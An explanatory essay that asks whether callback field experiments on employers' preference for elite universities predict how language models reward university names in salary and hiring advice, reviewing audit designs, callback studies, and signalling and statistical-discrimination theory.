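# Do employer callback experiments predict that language models reward elite universities in their advice?

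## What would it mean for a language model to reward a university's name?

Economists have measured how much a university's name matters to employers by sending out fictitious job applications. They give two applicants similar records, except that only one lists an elite university, and count the replies each gets. Recruiters now ask language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which candidate to interview, and graduates ask them what salary to request. Because the models learned from text that people wrote, they might have picked up any preference employers have for elite universities. This could be true in several senses, some much weaker than others.

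Suppose a recent graduate tells a chatbot that Google is hiring them as a program manager in the San Francisco Bay Area, and that they have a degree in economics from Harvard and two years of relevant internships. They ask for a single dollar figure to open the salary negotiation with. A second message is identical except that it names Bridgewater State University instead of Harvard. The universities are only examples, but the template comes from *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*, in which Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2024) left blanks for the university, the degree subject and the graduate's pronouns, and sent the completed prompts to four versions of ChatGPT.

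Suppose the model answers $130,000 to the Harvard message and $122,000 to the Bridgewater message. The $8,000 difference is a name effect, meaning the change in an outcome caused by the university's name when everything else in the application or prompt is held fixed. Saying that the model "rewards" Harvard only describes this difference and implies no attitude toward Harvard. The difference doesn't show whether Harvard raised the figure or Bridgewater lowered it, so Geiger and colleagues included a control prompt that mentions no university.

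The name effect is easily confused with the attendance effect, the change in a person's skills or earnings caused by studying at a university. *Diversifying Society's Leaders?* (Chetty, Deming and Friedman, 2026) estimated an attendance effect from applicants on the waiting lists of highly selective American colleges, where admission decisions are partly idiosyncratic. Attending an "Ivy-Plus" college (the Ivy League, Stanford, MIT, Duke or Chicago) instead of the average flagship public college raised a student's chance of reaching the top 1 percent of earners by half. That figure does not separate what students learned from how employers later reacted to the name, so an attendance effect on earnings can include a name effect.

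The reverse case, a name effect with no difference in attendance, is harder to find, but hundreds of Chinese colleges created one by changing their names. In *Signals, Information, and the Value of College Names*, Eble and Hu (2022) sent employers nearly 7,500 pairs of similar résumés. Both applicants in a pair had gone to the same college, but one résumé used its old name and the other its new one, so the name differed while the education did not. Geiger and colleagues went further and put Hogwarts in some of their prompts. Nobody has studied there, so any change in the recommended salary comes from the name alone.

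### From invented applicants to paired prompts

Ordinary employment records cannot isolate the effect of a university's name, because graduates of elite universities differ from other graduates in many ways, and employers see more of those differences than researchers do. In a callback field experiment, researchers avoid this problem by sending real employers fictitious applications that differ in one feature and counting the replies.

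The best-known callback experiment concerns race, but later studies of universities use the same method. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, began with résumés that real people had posted on job sites. They removed the names and contact details and sorted the résumés into a stronger and a weaker pool. To disguise where the résumés came from, they used Boston résumés in Chicago and Chicago résumés in Boston. For most job advertisements, they chose two résumés from each pool and randomly gave one of the two a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. They set up voicemail lines for employers' replies, with separate numbers for different groups of applicants. Between July 2001 and May 2002, they sent nearly 5,000 résumés in response to more than 1,300 advertisements.

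When an experiment varies the university instead of the personal name, each application has two possible outcomes, the reply it would get with an elite university listed and the reply it would get with another university. The name effect is the average difference between them. Only one outcome can be observed for each application, because the employer reads only one version. But if researchers choose the version at random, applications with and without the elite name will be alike on average in everything else, including things nobody measured. The difference between the two callback rates then estimates the name effect.

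The draw isolates the effect of the whole name, including everything it brings to mind. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) warns that a personal name "rarely points to one clean attribute," and the same is true of a university's name. Harvard suggests Massachusetts and money as well as academic selection. *Prestige over merit* (2025), an audit of models acting as peer reviewers, partly addressed this by pairing universities within a state: Harvard with Bridgewater State, roughly 30 miles away, and Stanford with California State University, Stanislaus. This removes most of the regional difference but not whatever the names suggest about the students' families.

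Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledged other weaknesses. They measured callbacks, not whether applicants were hired or what they were paid. They covered only newspaper advertisements, which are one of several ways to find work, and some employers may not have noticed the names or what they implied. Employers are more likely to notice a university listed under "Education" than the racial connotation of a first name, but a callback is just as crude an outcome when the university varies.

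A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn text into probabilities for what comes next. Developers set the weights by having the model predict the next word across terabytes of text, much of it from the internet, and adjusting them to reduce its errors. In post-training, they adjust the weights again, for example with sample answers and ratings of answers, which shapes how the model responds to users and what it declines to do. The weights normally stay fixed while the model answers questions, so they don't change when it gives advice about a Harvard graduate or when that graduate later succeeds or fails in the job. Some chatbots keep notes on a user and add them to later prompts, which changes the model's input without changing the weights.

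A paired-prompt audit gives a model pairs of prompts that differ in one feature and compares the answers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports an audit designed as a direct counterpart of a callback experiment, again about race. The researchers told each of fourteen models to act as a hiring manager, showed it a real job posting and one candidate profile, and asked whether it would offer the candidate a phone screen, accepting only "yes" or "no". Each model judged 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in the candidate's name.

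Yes-or-no answers allow two measures. The flip rate is the share of pairs in which swapping the feature changes the decision, and the net gap is the share that flip in one direction minus the share that flip in the other. For GPT-3.5, the oldest model in the panel, the flip rate was 5.8 percent, or 1,396 pairs. Of those flips, 953 favored the White name and 443 favored the Black one, so the net gap was only 510 pairs, or 2.1 percentage points. A model can have a high flip rate and no net preference if its flips cancel out. It can also have a preference that its yes-or-no decisions don't reveal. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, asked models whether to invest in a start-up, and how much, while varying the founder's name and university. GPT-4.1 funded every founder, so its flip rate was zero, but it gave more money to founders from elite universities.

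An audit can ask the same model to judge the same candidate under both universities, which is a large advantage over experiments on employers. An employer who received the same résumé twice, from two different universities, would notice, so those experiments can compare universities only on average. When each prompt goes to the model as a fresh conversation, nothing carries over, and the comparison can be made for each candidate. Bertrand and Mullainathan also could not send as many résumés as they wished, because only so many new jobs appeared each week. Geiger and colleagues put 98,800 prompts to each of their four versions of ChatGPT in about a day, for $107.60 in total. Models usually choose their words with some randomness, but researchers can account for this by repeating prompts. Facchini, for example, submitted each of 216 founder profiles 25 times.

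Those 5,400 calls all went to one model and concerned one start-up. Repetition makes the estimate more precise, but it doesn't show whether the result holds for other models or start-ups. The 1,300 advertisements in Boston and Chicago reached many different people, and the callback gap is an average over all of them. A model audit averages over repeated answers from a single system, and its result may depend on details of the set-up that nobody meant to test. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes an experiment by Vohra and Ravikiran in which the choice between rating and ranking the applicants had effects comparable to those of the applicants' demographics.

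Any claim about a model's preferences should also say when the model was tested. Of the four models that Facchini audited in September 2025, only one was still available under the same name and by the same route a year later. It showed a different overall pattern of preferences when given identical prompts, though it still favored elite universities.

### Who is asking

Geiger and colleagues wrote two versions of their salary template. In the first, the graduate asks for personal advice, which is advice about one's own choices. In the second, a hiring manager at Google describes the same graduate and asks what opening offer to make. This is selector advice, which is advice to someone who is judging or choosing among other people. Facchini's imaginary investor also asks for selector advice, as does anyone who gives a chatbot a pile of résumés and asks for the best five.

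Callback experiments measure how employers select applicants, so they are best suited to predicting the advice a model gives to people making such selections. They are less closely linked to the advice it gives applicants, because an employer's preference for Harvard graduates doesn't settle what a Harvard graduate should do about it. Perhaps the graduate should ask for more money because employers will pay it. A model that recommends a higher figure for that reason would be predicting how employers respond to the university's name. The user benefits if that prediction is right, but may annoy the employer by asking for too much if it is wrong.

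Personal advice also differs according to whether the user mentions a university they attended or is choosing one. The graduate negotiating with Google has already finished studying, so the only issue is whether the advice changes with the university's name. An eighteen-year-old with two offers is asking about the universities themselves, and the attendance effect is a good reason to prefer one. A model that recommends the Ivy-Plus college may just be passing on the kind of result that Chetty and colleagues report.

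To find a name effect in such advice, an auditor would have to keep the facts about a college fixed and change only its name. The Chinese renamings come close to that. Eble and Hu found that renamed colleges drew students with higher entrance-exam scores, and that the gain was larger when the new name misled people about where the college was. But this is evidence about how people choose colleges, and callback rates are only indirectly relevant to that choice.

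### What would count as a successful prediction

In the weakest sense, employers' behavior predicts a model's if the two go in the same direction, so that the model favors the elite name if employers do. This is worth knowing, but a model that generally associates famous names with good things would meet that standard even if its answers resembled an employer's in no other way.

A stronger claim is that the effects are similar in size. They can't be compared directly because callbacks are measured in percentage points and salary advice in dollars. One solution is to express the effect of a name in terms of something else on the résumé, such as years of experience. Bertrand and Mullainathan found that the callback rate was 3.2 percentage points higher for White names than for Black names, and that an extra year of experience raised it by about 0.4 points. A White name therefore had about the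 same effect as eight more years of experience. An auditor can vary both the university and the years of experience in a prompt and calculate the same ratio for a model.

The most demanding claim is that the model and employers respond alike when conditions change. The university's name might matter less when the application includes a work sample or a strong reference, because the reader has better information about the candidate. If that information reduces the name's effect on employers but not on the model, then the employer experiments predict the average effect but not how it works.

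In practice, a model can meet one of these standards and not another. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, used an experiment in which 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines, some with a credibility label, and gave models the same task along with a description of each participant. The label had a statistically significant effect on the ratings of people and of every model. It accounted for about 0.3 percent of the variation in people's ratings, 0.2 percent in GPT-5.2's, and 17 percent in a small Llama model's. For Gemma, another small model, the label had a smaller overall effect than it did for people, but the effect depended more on the participant's politics.

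Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, found something similar across 156 experiments with models that are now old. The models reproduced 73 to 81 percent of the main effects but only 46 to 63 percent of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. The effects in the models were consistently larger than those in humans.

Intuition is also a poor guide to how employers respond to résumés. Bertrand and Mullainathan found that stronger résumés widened the racial gap in callbacks. White applicants with stronger résumés got 27 percent more callbacks, while Black applicants got only 8 percent more, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. One might have expected stronger résumés to narrow the gap by reassuring employers who had doubts about Black applicants.

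## Do employers reply more often to graduates of elite universities?

American employers seem to reply more often to graduates of the most famous universities. The main evidence is a callback experiment in *Discrimination in the credential society* (Gaddis, 2015). Researchers who compared universities closer in reputation have mostly found small differences or none. Perhaps employers care only about the top few names. But some of their experiments were too small to detect a modest preference, and employers may not call back applicants who interest them if they expect to lose them to a better offer.

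### Harvard, Stanford and Duke

Gaddis first reported the experiment in a dissertation, *A Matter of Degrees* (2013). He used computer-generated matched pairs of candidates to apply for 1,008 jobs listed on a national job-search website, in three metropolitan regions of the United States. The elite graduates came from Harvard, Stanford or Duke, and the others came from less selective institutions. Gaddis also varied the candidates' race and gender, so the experiment can show whether an elite degree helps a Black applicant as much as a White one.

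An elite degree brought more replies for every group, but the racial gap remained. According to *‘Elite’ degrees give African Americans little advantage in job market*, an article in the University of Michigan's newspaper, The University Record, White graduates of less selective universities needed to send nine résumés to expect one reply, while Black graduates needed to send fifteen. Those figures correspond to reply rates of about 11 and 7 percent. White graduates of elite universities had the highest reply rate. Black graduates of elite universities did only as well as White graduates of less selective ones, so an elite degree raised the reply rate for Black applicants by about four percentage points, or two-thirds.

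Gaddis also found that the employers who responded to Black candidates were offering lower starting salaries and lower-quality jobs than those who responded to comparable White candidates. Reply rates alone would not have shown this difference.

The overall size of the name effect is less certain because the sources disagree. Mihut (2021), in *Does prestige lead to discrimination in the labor market?*, cites the dissertation for callback rates of 10 percent for the elite universities and 6.4 percent for the others, a ratio of about 1.6. The newspaper's figures imply a higher rate for the less selective universities. If White graduates heard back from one employer in nine and Black graduates from one in fifteen, and there were equal numbers of each, their combined rate should be about 8.9 percent. The two sources probably use different measures. The newspaper refers to any "response", and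 the lower rates may cover only a narrower kind of reply, such as an invitation to interview.

On the lower figures, naming an elite university raised the reply rate by 3.6 percentage points. If half of the 2,016 applications named one, the 95 percent confidence interval (the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well) is about 1 to 6 points. This is good evidence of an effect, but the effect could be much smaller or larger than the 3.2-point racial gap that Bertrand and Mullainathan found.

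### Highly ranked but less famous

Mihut's own experiment led to the opposite conclusion, that employers in skilled occupations respond to a candidate's skills and not to the university's prestige. It covered 1,200 entry-level openings in accounting and information technology, 400 each in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Each employer received two applications, one from a candidate who met most of the usual requirements for such a job and one from a candidate who met few. Mihut randomly and independently assigned each candidate either a high-ranked university or a lower-ranked one in the same city.

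Mihut defined a good match by the most common requirements in at least 25 accounting and 50 IT advertisements in each country, and built the résumés from parts of real ones. Recruiters commented on the drafts and agreed that the gap between the strong and weak versions was large. The design therefore allows a direct comparison between the effect of a university's name and the effect of being qualified for the job.

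Mihut chose universities more cautiously than Gaddis did, and didn't publish their names. Each country had one high-ranked university, which had to have been in the world's top 100 in three global rankings throughout 2012 to 2016. Mihut excluded Harvard, Stanford, MIT, Oxford and Cambridge, partly because some of them don't offer accounting degrees. The lower-ranked universities were respectable too. In the United States, the study compared a university in the national top 40 with one that was missing from the national ranking but had appeared in a global one.

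The experiment also left out the most famous universities for a strategic reason. *The Impact of University Prestige in the Employment Process* (Mihut, 2019), the dissertation behind the article, says the aim was to "prove a hard case". If employers favored even a moderately prestigious university, they would presumably favor Harvard more. But this reasoning works only if the experiment finds an effect, because employers who are indifferent between a university ranked thirtieth and one ranked two-hundredth might still be impressed by Harvard.

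Skills had a very large effect. Well-matched applications received callbacks 19.1 percent of the time and poorly matched ones 3.9 percent, so a good match made a callback nearly five times as likely. The figure in the article's abstract, "79% more likely", is a misreading of the statistical model and greatly understates the effect. The model gives an odds ratio of about 0.21, which means that a poor match lowered the odds of a callback (the number of callbacks for each application without one) by 79 percent.

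The university's name made little difference to callbacks. Mihut counted 142 callbacks from 1,189 applications naming the high-ranked university (11.9 percent) and 134 from 1,211 naming the lower-ranked one (11.1 percent). This gap of 0.9 points is about one-seventeenth of the gap between good and poor matches for the job. That ratio depends on how unsuitable Mihut made the weaker candidates, and the qualified applicants a real employer chooses among would differ less in skill.

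The result is compatible with either no name effect or a modest one. Treating the applications as independent gives a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.7 points in favor of the lower-ranked university to 3.4 points in favor of the higher-ranked one. Mihut chose the sample size to detect a much larger gap, roughly one callback per ten applications against one per fifteen, so the experiment was unlikely to detect a one-point preference. It is fair to say that the experiment found no statistically significant effect, but the article's broader claim that prestige doesn't predict recruitment outcomes is too strong.

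Mihut's regression model allows the effect of prestige to differ between well-matched and poorly matched applicants, so its main prestige coefficient describes only the well-matched ones. That coefficient is almost zero, at −0.018, with a standard error (the typical size of the error that chance introduces into an estimate) of 0.147. A more prestigious university could have changed a well-matched applicant's odds of a callback by anything from a reduction of about 24 percent to an increase of about 36 percent.

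For poorly matched applicants, the callback rates were 4.8 percent with the high-ranked university and 3.0 percent with the other. The ratio is 1.6, the same as in Gaddis's experiment, but it rests on 29 callbacks against 18, so the gap could be due to chance. Mihut also found no statistically significant difference in the effect of prestige between the two groups (p = 0.16), so the experiment doesn't establish that a good name helps most when the rest of the résumé is weak.

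There was also no clear pattern by country or occupation. The reply rate for graduates of the high-ranked university was 1.8 points higher in the United Kingdom, 0.3 points higher in the United States, and the same in Australia. It was 2.6 points higher in IT and 0.8 points lower in accounting. All of these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

Mihut also lost many replies from employers who phoned the applicants' Skype numbers. Some callers left no message or an inaudible one, and Mihut couldn't trace 45 percent of the calls, some of which may have been spam. If the losses were unrelated to the university on the résumé, as Mihut argues, they lowered the measured callback rates and made the estimates less precise but didn't favor either university.

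### Do the two experiments disagree?

The two experiments' results differ less than their conclusions do. An elite university's name raised the reply rate by 3.6 percentage points in Gaddis's experiment and 0.9 in Mihut's, and the difference between those estimates is only about one and a half times its standard error. The ratios of the reply rates, 1.6 and 1.1, are further apart, at about two standard errors. The American part of Mihut's experiment had only 800 applications, and its margin of error, about four points either way, includes Gaddis's result.

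If the difference is real, it could have several causes. Gaddis used more famous universities and didn't choose jobs by occupation, while Mihut deliberately picked two fields in which employers look for specific skills. Employers can check a programmer's résumé for particular programming languages, but they have less to check when hiring a management trainee, so the university's name may impress them more.

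Recent work on race gives this second explanation some support. Nunley, Seals and Wang (2026) sent 36,880 applications to 9,220 American advertisements for new graduates and found that racial gaps in callbacks varied with the job's tasks. In management occupations, callbacks for Black men were at least 28 percent lower. Nunley, Seals and Wang propose a model in which discrimination grows with the share of a hiring decision that depends on subjective judgment instead of facts an employer can verify. Whether a preference for elite universities follows the same pattern is an open question, but if it does, that would explain why accountants and programmers from well-ranked universities gained so little.

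A British experiment suggests that the advantage may not be limited to the most famous American universities. Michelle Jackson (2009) applied to 2,560 companies, varying the applicant's university, degree level, sex and signs of social class. Mihut reports that the callback rate was 2.1 percent for the high-ranked university and 0.8 percent for the low-ranked one, a larger ratio than Gaddis's. But at those rates, 2,560 applications produce only a few dozen replies, too few for much analysis.

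### Public and for-profit colleges

Several American experiments have varied the college on résumés to test whether employers distrust for-profit colleges, which are run as businesses and often teach online. *The value of postsecondary credentials in the labor market* (Deming, Yuchtman and colleagues, 2016) found that applicants with a business degree from an online for-profit college were 22 percent less likely to get a callback than those with one from a nonselective public college.

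This is a name effect, but neither college in the comparison was elite, so it isn't evidence that employers favor elite universities. Employers may doubt the quality of online teaching, or have heard about the poor completion rates of for-profit colleges, yet have no preference among traditional universities.

The same experiment also compares levels of prestige, because the public colleges differed in selectivity. In the spring and summer of 2014, the researchers sent more than 9,500 résumés to business and health employers in New York, Chicago, Los Angeles, Miami and the San Francisco Bay Area. They used a job board that carried about a fifth of American vacancies, according to Deming (2017). When a business job required a bachelor's degree, the employer generally received two applications from graduates of for-profit colleges, one from a graduate of a less selective public college and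 one from a graduate of a more selective one. In California, the two public options were California State University and the more selective University of California.

For these jobs, callback rates were almost identical for more and less selective public colleges. The rate was 9.1 percent for the less selective colleges, and greater selectivity added less than a tenth of a percentage point, with a margin of error of about two points either way. J-PAL, a research center that summarizes experiments on poverty, likewise reports that the advantage of public over for-profit degrees held regardless of selectivity. The small effect of selectivity agrees with Mihut's result, which came from a similar comparison between a well-regarded university and an ordinary one.

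Other results suggest that employers often pay little attention to the college. For business jobs that didn't require a bachelor's degree, Deming and colleagues found no significant difference between applicants with a two-year degree, from either kind of college, and applicants who had only finished high school. In a similar experiment on certificates and two-year degrees, Rajeev Darolia and colleagues (2015) also found no significant difference between applicants who had attended a for-profit college, a public college or no college.

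The average combines different results for White and non-White applicants, however. Among jobs with no educational requirement, White applicants with a degree got more callbacks than those without one, but non-White applicants got no such benefit, as J-PAL notes. In Gaddis's experiment, by contrast, an elite degree helped both Black and White candidates.

Deming and colleagues found that applicants with for-profit credentials received fewer callbacks for health jobs unless the job required an external sign of quality, such as an occupational license. Licensed nurses have passed the same examination wherever they trained, so an employer learns less from the college's name.

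### What a callback leaves out

In an early analysis of their data, Deming and colleagues found that graduates of the more selective public universities were more likely to hear from employers offering high salaries, but less likely to hear from those offering low ones. The low-paying employers probably expected these applicants to turn them down, since it would be strange if they thought that graduates of better universities were worse workers.

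An employer's expected gain from pursuing an applicant is roughly *a* × *v* − *c*, where *a* is the probability that the applicant would accept an offer, *v* is their value to the employer if hired, and *c* is the cost of recruiting them. A degree from an elite university may raise *v* and lower *a*. Suppose an employer values a Harvard graduate at 12 and a Bridgewater graduate at 9, but thinks the Harvard graduate has a 50 percent chance of accepting an offer and the Bridgewater graduate an 80 percent chance. Before costs, the expected gains are 6 and 7.2. An employer with one interview slot would call the Bridgewater graduate even though they believed the Harvard graduate was better.

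A callback experiment records only whether an employer calls back, so it can't separate the employer's view of a candidate's quality from the employer's guess about whether the candidate would accept the job. Kessler, Low and Sullivan (2018) point out that this may explain why researchers typically find that employers call back unemployed candidates more often than employed ones. The result is puzzling if callbacks measure perceived quality, but it makes sense if employers expect unemployed candidates to accept.

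Kessler and colleagues developed a method that separately measures how much employers want to hire a candidate and how likely they think the candidate is to accept. Employers rate résumés they know are hypothetical, and the researchers use the ratings to match them with real job-seekers, so employers who answer carelessly get worse matches. If the researchers varied the university, they could see whether an elite name raised the first rating and lowered the second, even if the two effects canceled out in callbacks. But the employers they studied were recruiting students from a single prestigious university, so their results don't provide that estimate.

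One drawback of this method is that employers know they are being studied, so their answers may be more respectable than their hiring decisions. But it shows what employers think of a candidate better than callbacks do, and that is closer to what a recruiter wants to know when asking a chatbot to score a résumé.

Employers have a reason not to call applicants they expect to turn down the job, and that reason is stronger for a Harvard graduate than for a graduate of a well-ranked public university. Callback experiments therefore probably understate the effect of a university's name for ordinary jobs. This could explain some of the null results, although Gaddis still found a clear preference for graduates of Harvard, Stanford and Duke.

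A callback is also weak evidence of whether the applicant would get the job. In Deming and colleagues' experiment, the callback rate was 8.2 percent when they counted any personal reply, but 4.1 percent for messages containing the word "interview". Their main conclusions were the same under both definitions. Somewhat reassuringly, in studies that send people to apply in person, groups usually differ in job offers about as much as they differ in interview invitations.

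Employers may use interviews to learn about candidates they are unsure of, so a university's graduates could receive more callbacks without receiving more offers. Suppose two universities produce equally good graduates on average, but one produces more excellent graduates and more poor ones. An employer who wants only the best might interview more people from that university and reject most of them. Callback experiments also can't show what an employer would have paid an applicant, because the applicants don't exist. Gaddis could only record the salaries of the jobs whose employers replied.

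Finally, the experiments cover only applications that strangers send in for advertised jobs. As Mihut notes, the sociologist Lauren Rivera found in *Pedigree* (2015) that top American law and finance firms recruit at events on a few elite campuses and rarely consider students from elsewhere. A fictitious applicant can't attend those events. The university may therefore matter most in a part of the labor market that callback experiments don't cover.

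### How consistent is the name effect?

The table separates comparisons of prestige from comparisons between public and for-profit colleges. The outcome in every row is a callback, though the researchers didn't all define callbacks the same way.

| Experiment | Country | Contrast | Callback rates or effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prestige** | | | |
| Gaddis | United States | Harvard, Stanford or Duke vs. less selective universities | 10% vs. 6.4%, as cited by Mihut |
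| Mihut | United States | Top-40 university vs. lower-ranked university | 10.2% vs. 9.9%; not significant |
| Mihut | United Kingdom | Top-20 university vs. lower-ranked university | 16.5% vs. 14.7%; not significant |
| Mihut | Australia | Group of Eight university vs. lower-ranked university | 8.9% vs. 8.9% |
| Jackson | United Kingdom | High-ranked vs. low-ranked university | 2.1% vs. 0.8%; few replies |
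| Deming and colleagues | United States | More selective vs. less selective public college, business jobs | Less than 0.1 points; not significant |
| **Type of college** | | | |
| Deming and colleagues | United States | Online for-profit vs. nonselective public college, business jobs | 22% fewer callbacks for the for-profit college |
| Darolia and colleagues | United States | For-profit vs. public college, certificates and two-year degrees | No significant difference |

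The less prestigious university did not do better overall in any of the prestige comparisons, so the direction of the effect is fairly consistent, but its size varies. The evidence for a substantial effect comes mainly from Gaddis, whose experiment is the only one here with both a wide gap in prestige and enough replies to measure the effect. That experiment used three elite universities in one country. For a university that is well ranked but not elite, the best estimate is an advantage of less than one percentage point, and there may be no advantage at all.

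## Why might an employer respond to the name?

An employer reading a résumé already knows the applicant's degree subject, work experience and perhaps grades. An employer who still prefers the applicant from Harvard either infers something from the name that the rest of the résumé doesn't show, or values the name for its own sake. Economists have mostly pursued the first explanation. Their two main theories, signalling and statistical discrimination, both treat the name as a clue to how well a person will work.

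### A credential that only able people find worthwhile

Signalling theory holds that employers can infer ability from a credential because able people can obtain it more easily than others. Spence (1973) showed in *Job Market Signaling* that this inference can work even if studying for the credential teaches nothing useful.

Suppose able workers produce 20 more than other workers, and employers pay 20 more to anyone with a certain credential. Obtaining it costs an able person 10 and anyone else 30, counting effort as well as money. An able person therefore gains 10 by obtaining it, while anyone else would lose 10. Because only able people obtain the credential, employers find that workers who have it do produce more, and they keep paying the premium.

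The premium has to lie between the two costs. If it were 8, nobody would pursue the credential. If it were 35, everybody would, and employers would soon notice that the people who had it were no better than average.

The result also depends on applicants anticipating how employers will respond. Able people who didn't know about the premium would see a cost of 10 and no return, so they wouldn't pay it. Some might still study for pleasure or because their parents had, and they might happen to be more able than average. Employers could then learn something from the credential, but Spence's explanation wouldn't apply, because in his model the premium itself attracts able people and leaves out the rest. Spence adds that applicants only have to weigh the wages on offer against the cost, without thinking of themselves as signalling.

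In Spence's example, one group of workers has a productivity of 1 and another has a productivity of 2. An amount *y* of education costs the first group *y* and the second group *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers will go without education if 1 is more than 2 − *y\**, that is, if *y\** is above 1. The more productive workers will get *y\** of education if 2 − *y\**/2 is more than 1, that is, if *y\** is below 2.

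Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers perfectly and confirms the employer's belief. A threshold of 1.9 sorts them no better than 1.1 but costs the productive workers more. If the two groups are the same size, even the productive workers would be better off if the credential didn't exist, because an employer who couldn't tell the groups apart would pay everyone 1.5. With the credential, they earn 2 but spend more than 0.5 on education, which leaves them with less than 1.5.

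Spence also describes a case in which the credential carries no information. The employer assumes that anyone without it belongs to the less productive group, and treats everyone who has it as average. If the credential costs little enough (less than 0.5 when the groups are equal in size), everyone obtains it to avoid the lower wage. The employer then never meets an applicant without it who could prove the assumption wrong. The case shows how an employer's requirement can persist without being useful, though it can't literally describe Harvard, which admits very few people.

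Spence measured education as a single quantity but noted that it could include the institution a person attended. Much of the difficulty of earning an elite degree lies in winning admission, which takes years of work that able students presumably find easier. Family money also helps. Chetty and colleagues found that children from the richest 1 percent of American families were more than twice as likely to attend an Ivy-Plus college as middle-class children with comparable test scores. Much of the difference came from admissions preferences for alumni's children, athletes and applicants with strong non-academic records, none of which predicted greater success after college. The more wealth helps applicants get in, the more the university's name indicates wealth rather than ability.

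In a callback experiment, a researcher assigns each applicant a university at random. The employers don't know this, so they respond as they would to a real applicant who had been admitted there. The experiment can therefore measure a response that employers developed by dealing with real graduates.

### Judging a graduate partly by the average

Statistical discrimination means judging a person partly by the average of their group because information about the person is incomplete. Edmund Phelps proposed the best-known version in 1972 to explain why employers treat workers of different races and sexes differently. Aigner and Cain restated it and worked out its implications in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets* (1977).

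In this version, the employer sees a score, such as a test result, that equals the applicant's true skill plus a random error. The employer also knows the average skill of the applicant's group. If skill and error both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the best estimate of the applicant's skill is

estimate = (1 − *g*) × group average + *g* × individual score

where *g* is the reliability of the score, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in skill. If *g* is 0, the score is pure noise and the employer should ignore it. If *g* is 1, the score is exactly right and the employer should ignore the group.

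Suppose that graduates of an elite university average 60 in skill, graduates of another university average 50, and one applicant from each scores 70. If *g* is 0.5, the employer estimates their skill at 65 and 60, a gap of 5 points. If *g* is 0.9, the estimates are 69 and 68, a gap of 1 point. Because the two applicants have the same score, the gap is (1 − *g*) × 10. The name effect therefore shrinks as information about the individual becomes more reliable, and it disappears when that information is perfect.

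This prediction concerns how reliable the information is, not how favorable. If both applicants scored 80 instead of 70, both estimates would rise by 5 points at *g* = 0.5, but the gap between them would still be 5. Experiments that compare strong résumés with weak ones, such as Mihut's and Bertrand and Mullainathan's, therefore don't test the theory cleanly. A better test would hold the applicant's apparent skill fixed and vary how far the employer can trust the evidence, for example by replacing a claim to know a programming language with a certified test result. Deming and colleagues came closer to such a test when they found that for-profit credentials did less harm in jobs requiring a license.

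Callbacks complicate the test further, because an employer turns each estimate into a yes or a no. Suppose the employer calls anyone with an estimate above 62. At *g* = 0.5, two applicants who both score 70 have estimates of 65 and 60 because of their universities' names, so only one gets a call. Two applicants who both score 80 have estimates of 70 and 65, so both get calls. The callback gap disappears at the higher score, although the employer relies on the university's name exactly as much.

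An elite name could also help if employers merely find its graduates easier to judge. Aigner and Cain consider two groups with the same average skill but scores of different reliability. For example, graduates of both universities might average 50, but an employer who has hired from the elite one for years might read its transcripts well (*g* = 0.8) and the other's poorly (*g* = 0.4). The elite name would then raise the estimate for an applicant who scores 70, from 58 to 66, and lower it for one who scores 30, from 42 to 34. An employer who interviews only people with high estimates would reject the low scorers either way, and so would call more elite graduates even though they were no better on average.

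Aigner and Cain also consider employers who dislike risk and mark down anyone they are unsure about. They doubt that this explains much, partly because a large firm can absorb a few bad hires.

Unlike signalling, statistical discrimination doesn't depend on why the groups differ. The elite university might select better students, teach them better, or both, and applicants don't have to respond to incentives. Signalling is one explanation of how the averages came to differ.

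### What employers learn after hiring

In employer learning, an employer relies less on the credential as it observes a worker's output. Each month of work is like another test score, so the employer's combined information about the worker becomes more reliable. With the numbers above, the estimates for two workers whose true skill is 70 might start 5 points apart on average and end 1 point apart.

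Elite graduates' wage advantage doesn't have to shrink over their careers. In *Learning and Wage Dynamics*, Farber and Gibbons (1996) showed that if employers' first estimates are right on average, what they learn later raises some graduates' wages and lowers others', and the group's average stays the same. Elite graduates would earn 60 on average and the others 50 throughout. A lasting premium for elite graduates therefore doesn't prove that employers are still rewarding the name.

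To detect learning, researchers need a measure of ability that employers can't see. *Employer Learning and Statistical Discrimination* (Altonji and Pierret, 2001) used the Armed Forces Qualification Test (AFQT) scores of 2,976 men, who took the test when they were young as participants in a long-running American survey. If employers rely on education at first and gradually discover ability, then as careers progress, AFQT scores should matter more for wages, and education should matter less among men with the same score.

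At the start of a career, a score one standard deviation higher made almost no difference to wages, but after ten years it raised them by about 7 percent. Over the same period, the effect of an extra year of education fell from between 8 and 9 percent to about 6 percent.

Altonji and Pierret's evidence is limited because they measured years of schooling, not which university a man had attended, though they mention school quality as something employers can easily observe. They also couldn't rule out that abler workers receive more training and so become more productive. In an earlier version of their paper, Farber and Gibbons (1991) had already concluded that a mixture of employers learning about their workers and on-the-job training was more plausible than either alone.

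The pattern is different for college graduates. In *Beyond Signaling and Human Capital*, Arcidiacono, Bayer and Hizmo (2010) used the same survey to compare men who stopped at high school with men who stopped at a four-year degree. For the high-school graduates, a higher AFQT score was worth almost nothing at first and about 13 percent after ten years. For the college graduates, it was worth almost 15 percent immediately and only about one point more ten years later. They concluded that employers can see a college graduate's ability almost perfectly from the beginning, and suggest that the college's name is one of the main things that reveal it.

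This gives the name a larger role than Altonji and Pierret's account does, but the evidence for that role is indirect. The survey data Arcidiacono and colleagues used didn't include the quality of each man's college, so they substituted admission-test scores. Among 224 people with SAT scores, those scores and the person's major, years in college and race accounted for 70 percent of the variation in AFQT scores. A college's name must reveal less than this, because it only indicates what kind of student the college usually admits, while an SAT score measures the individual.

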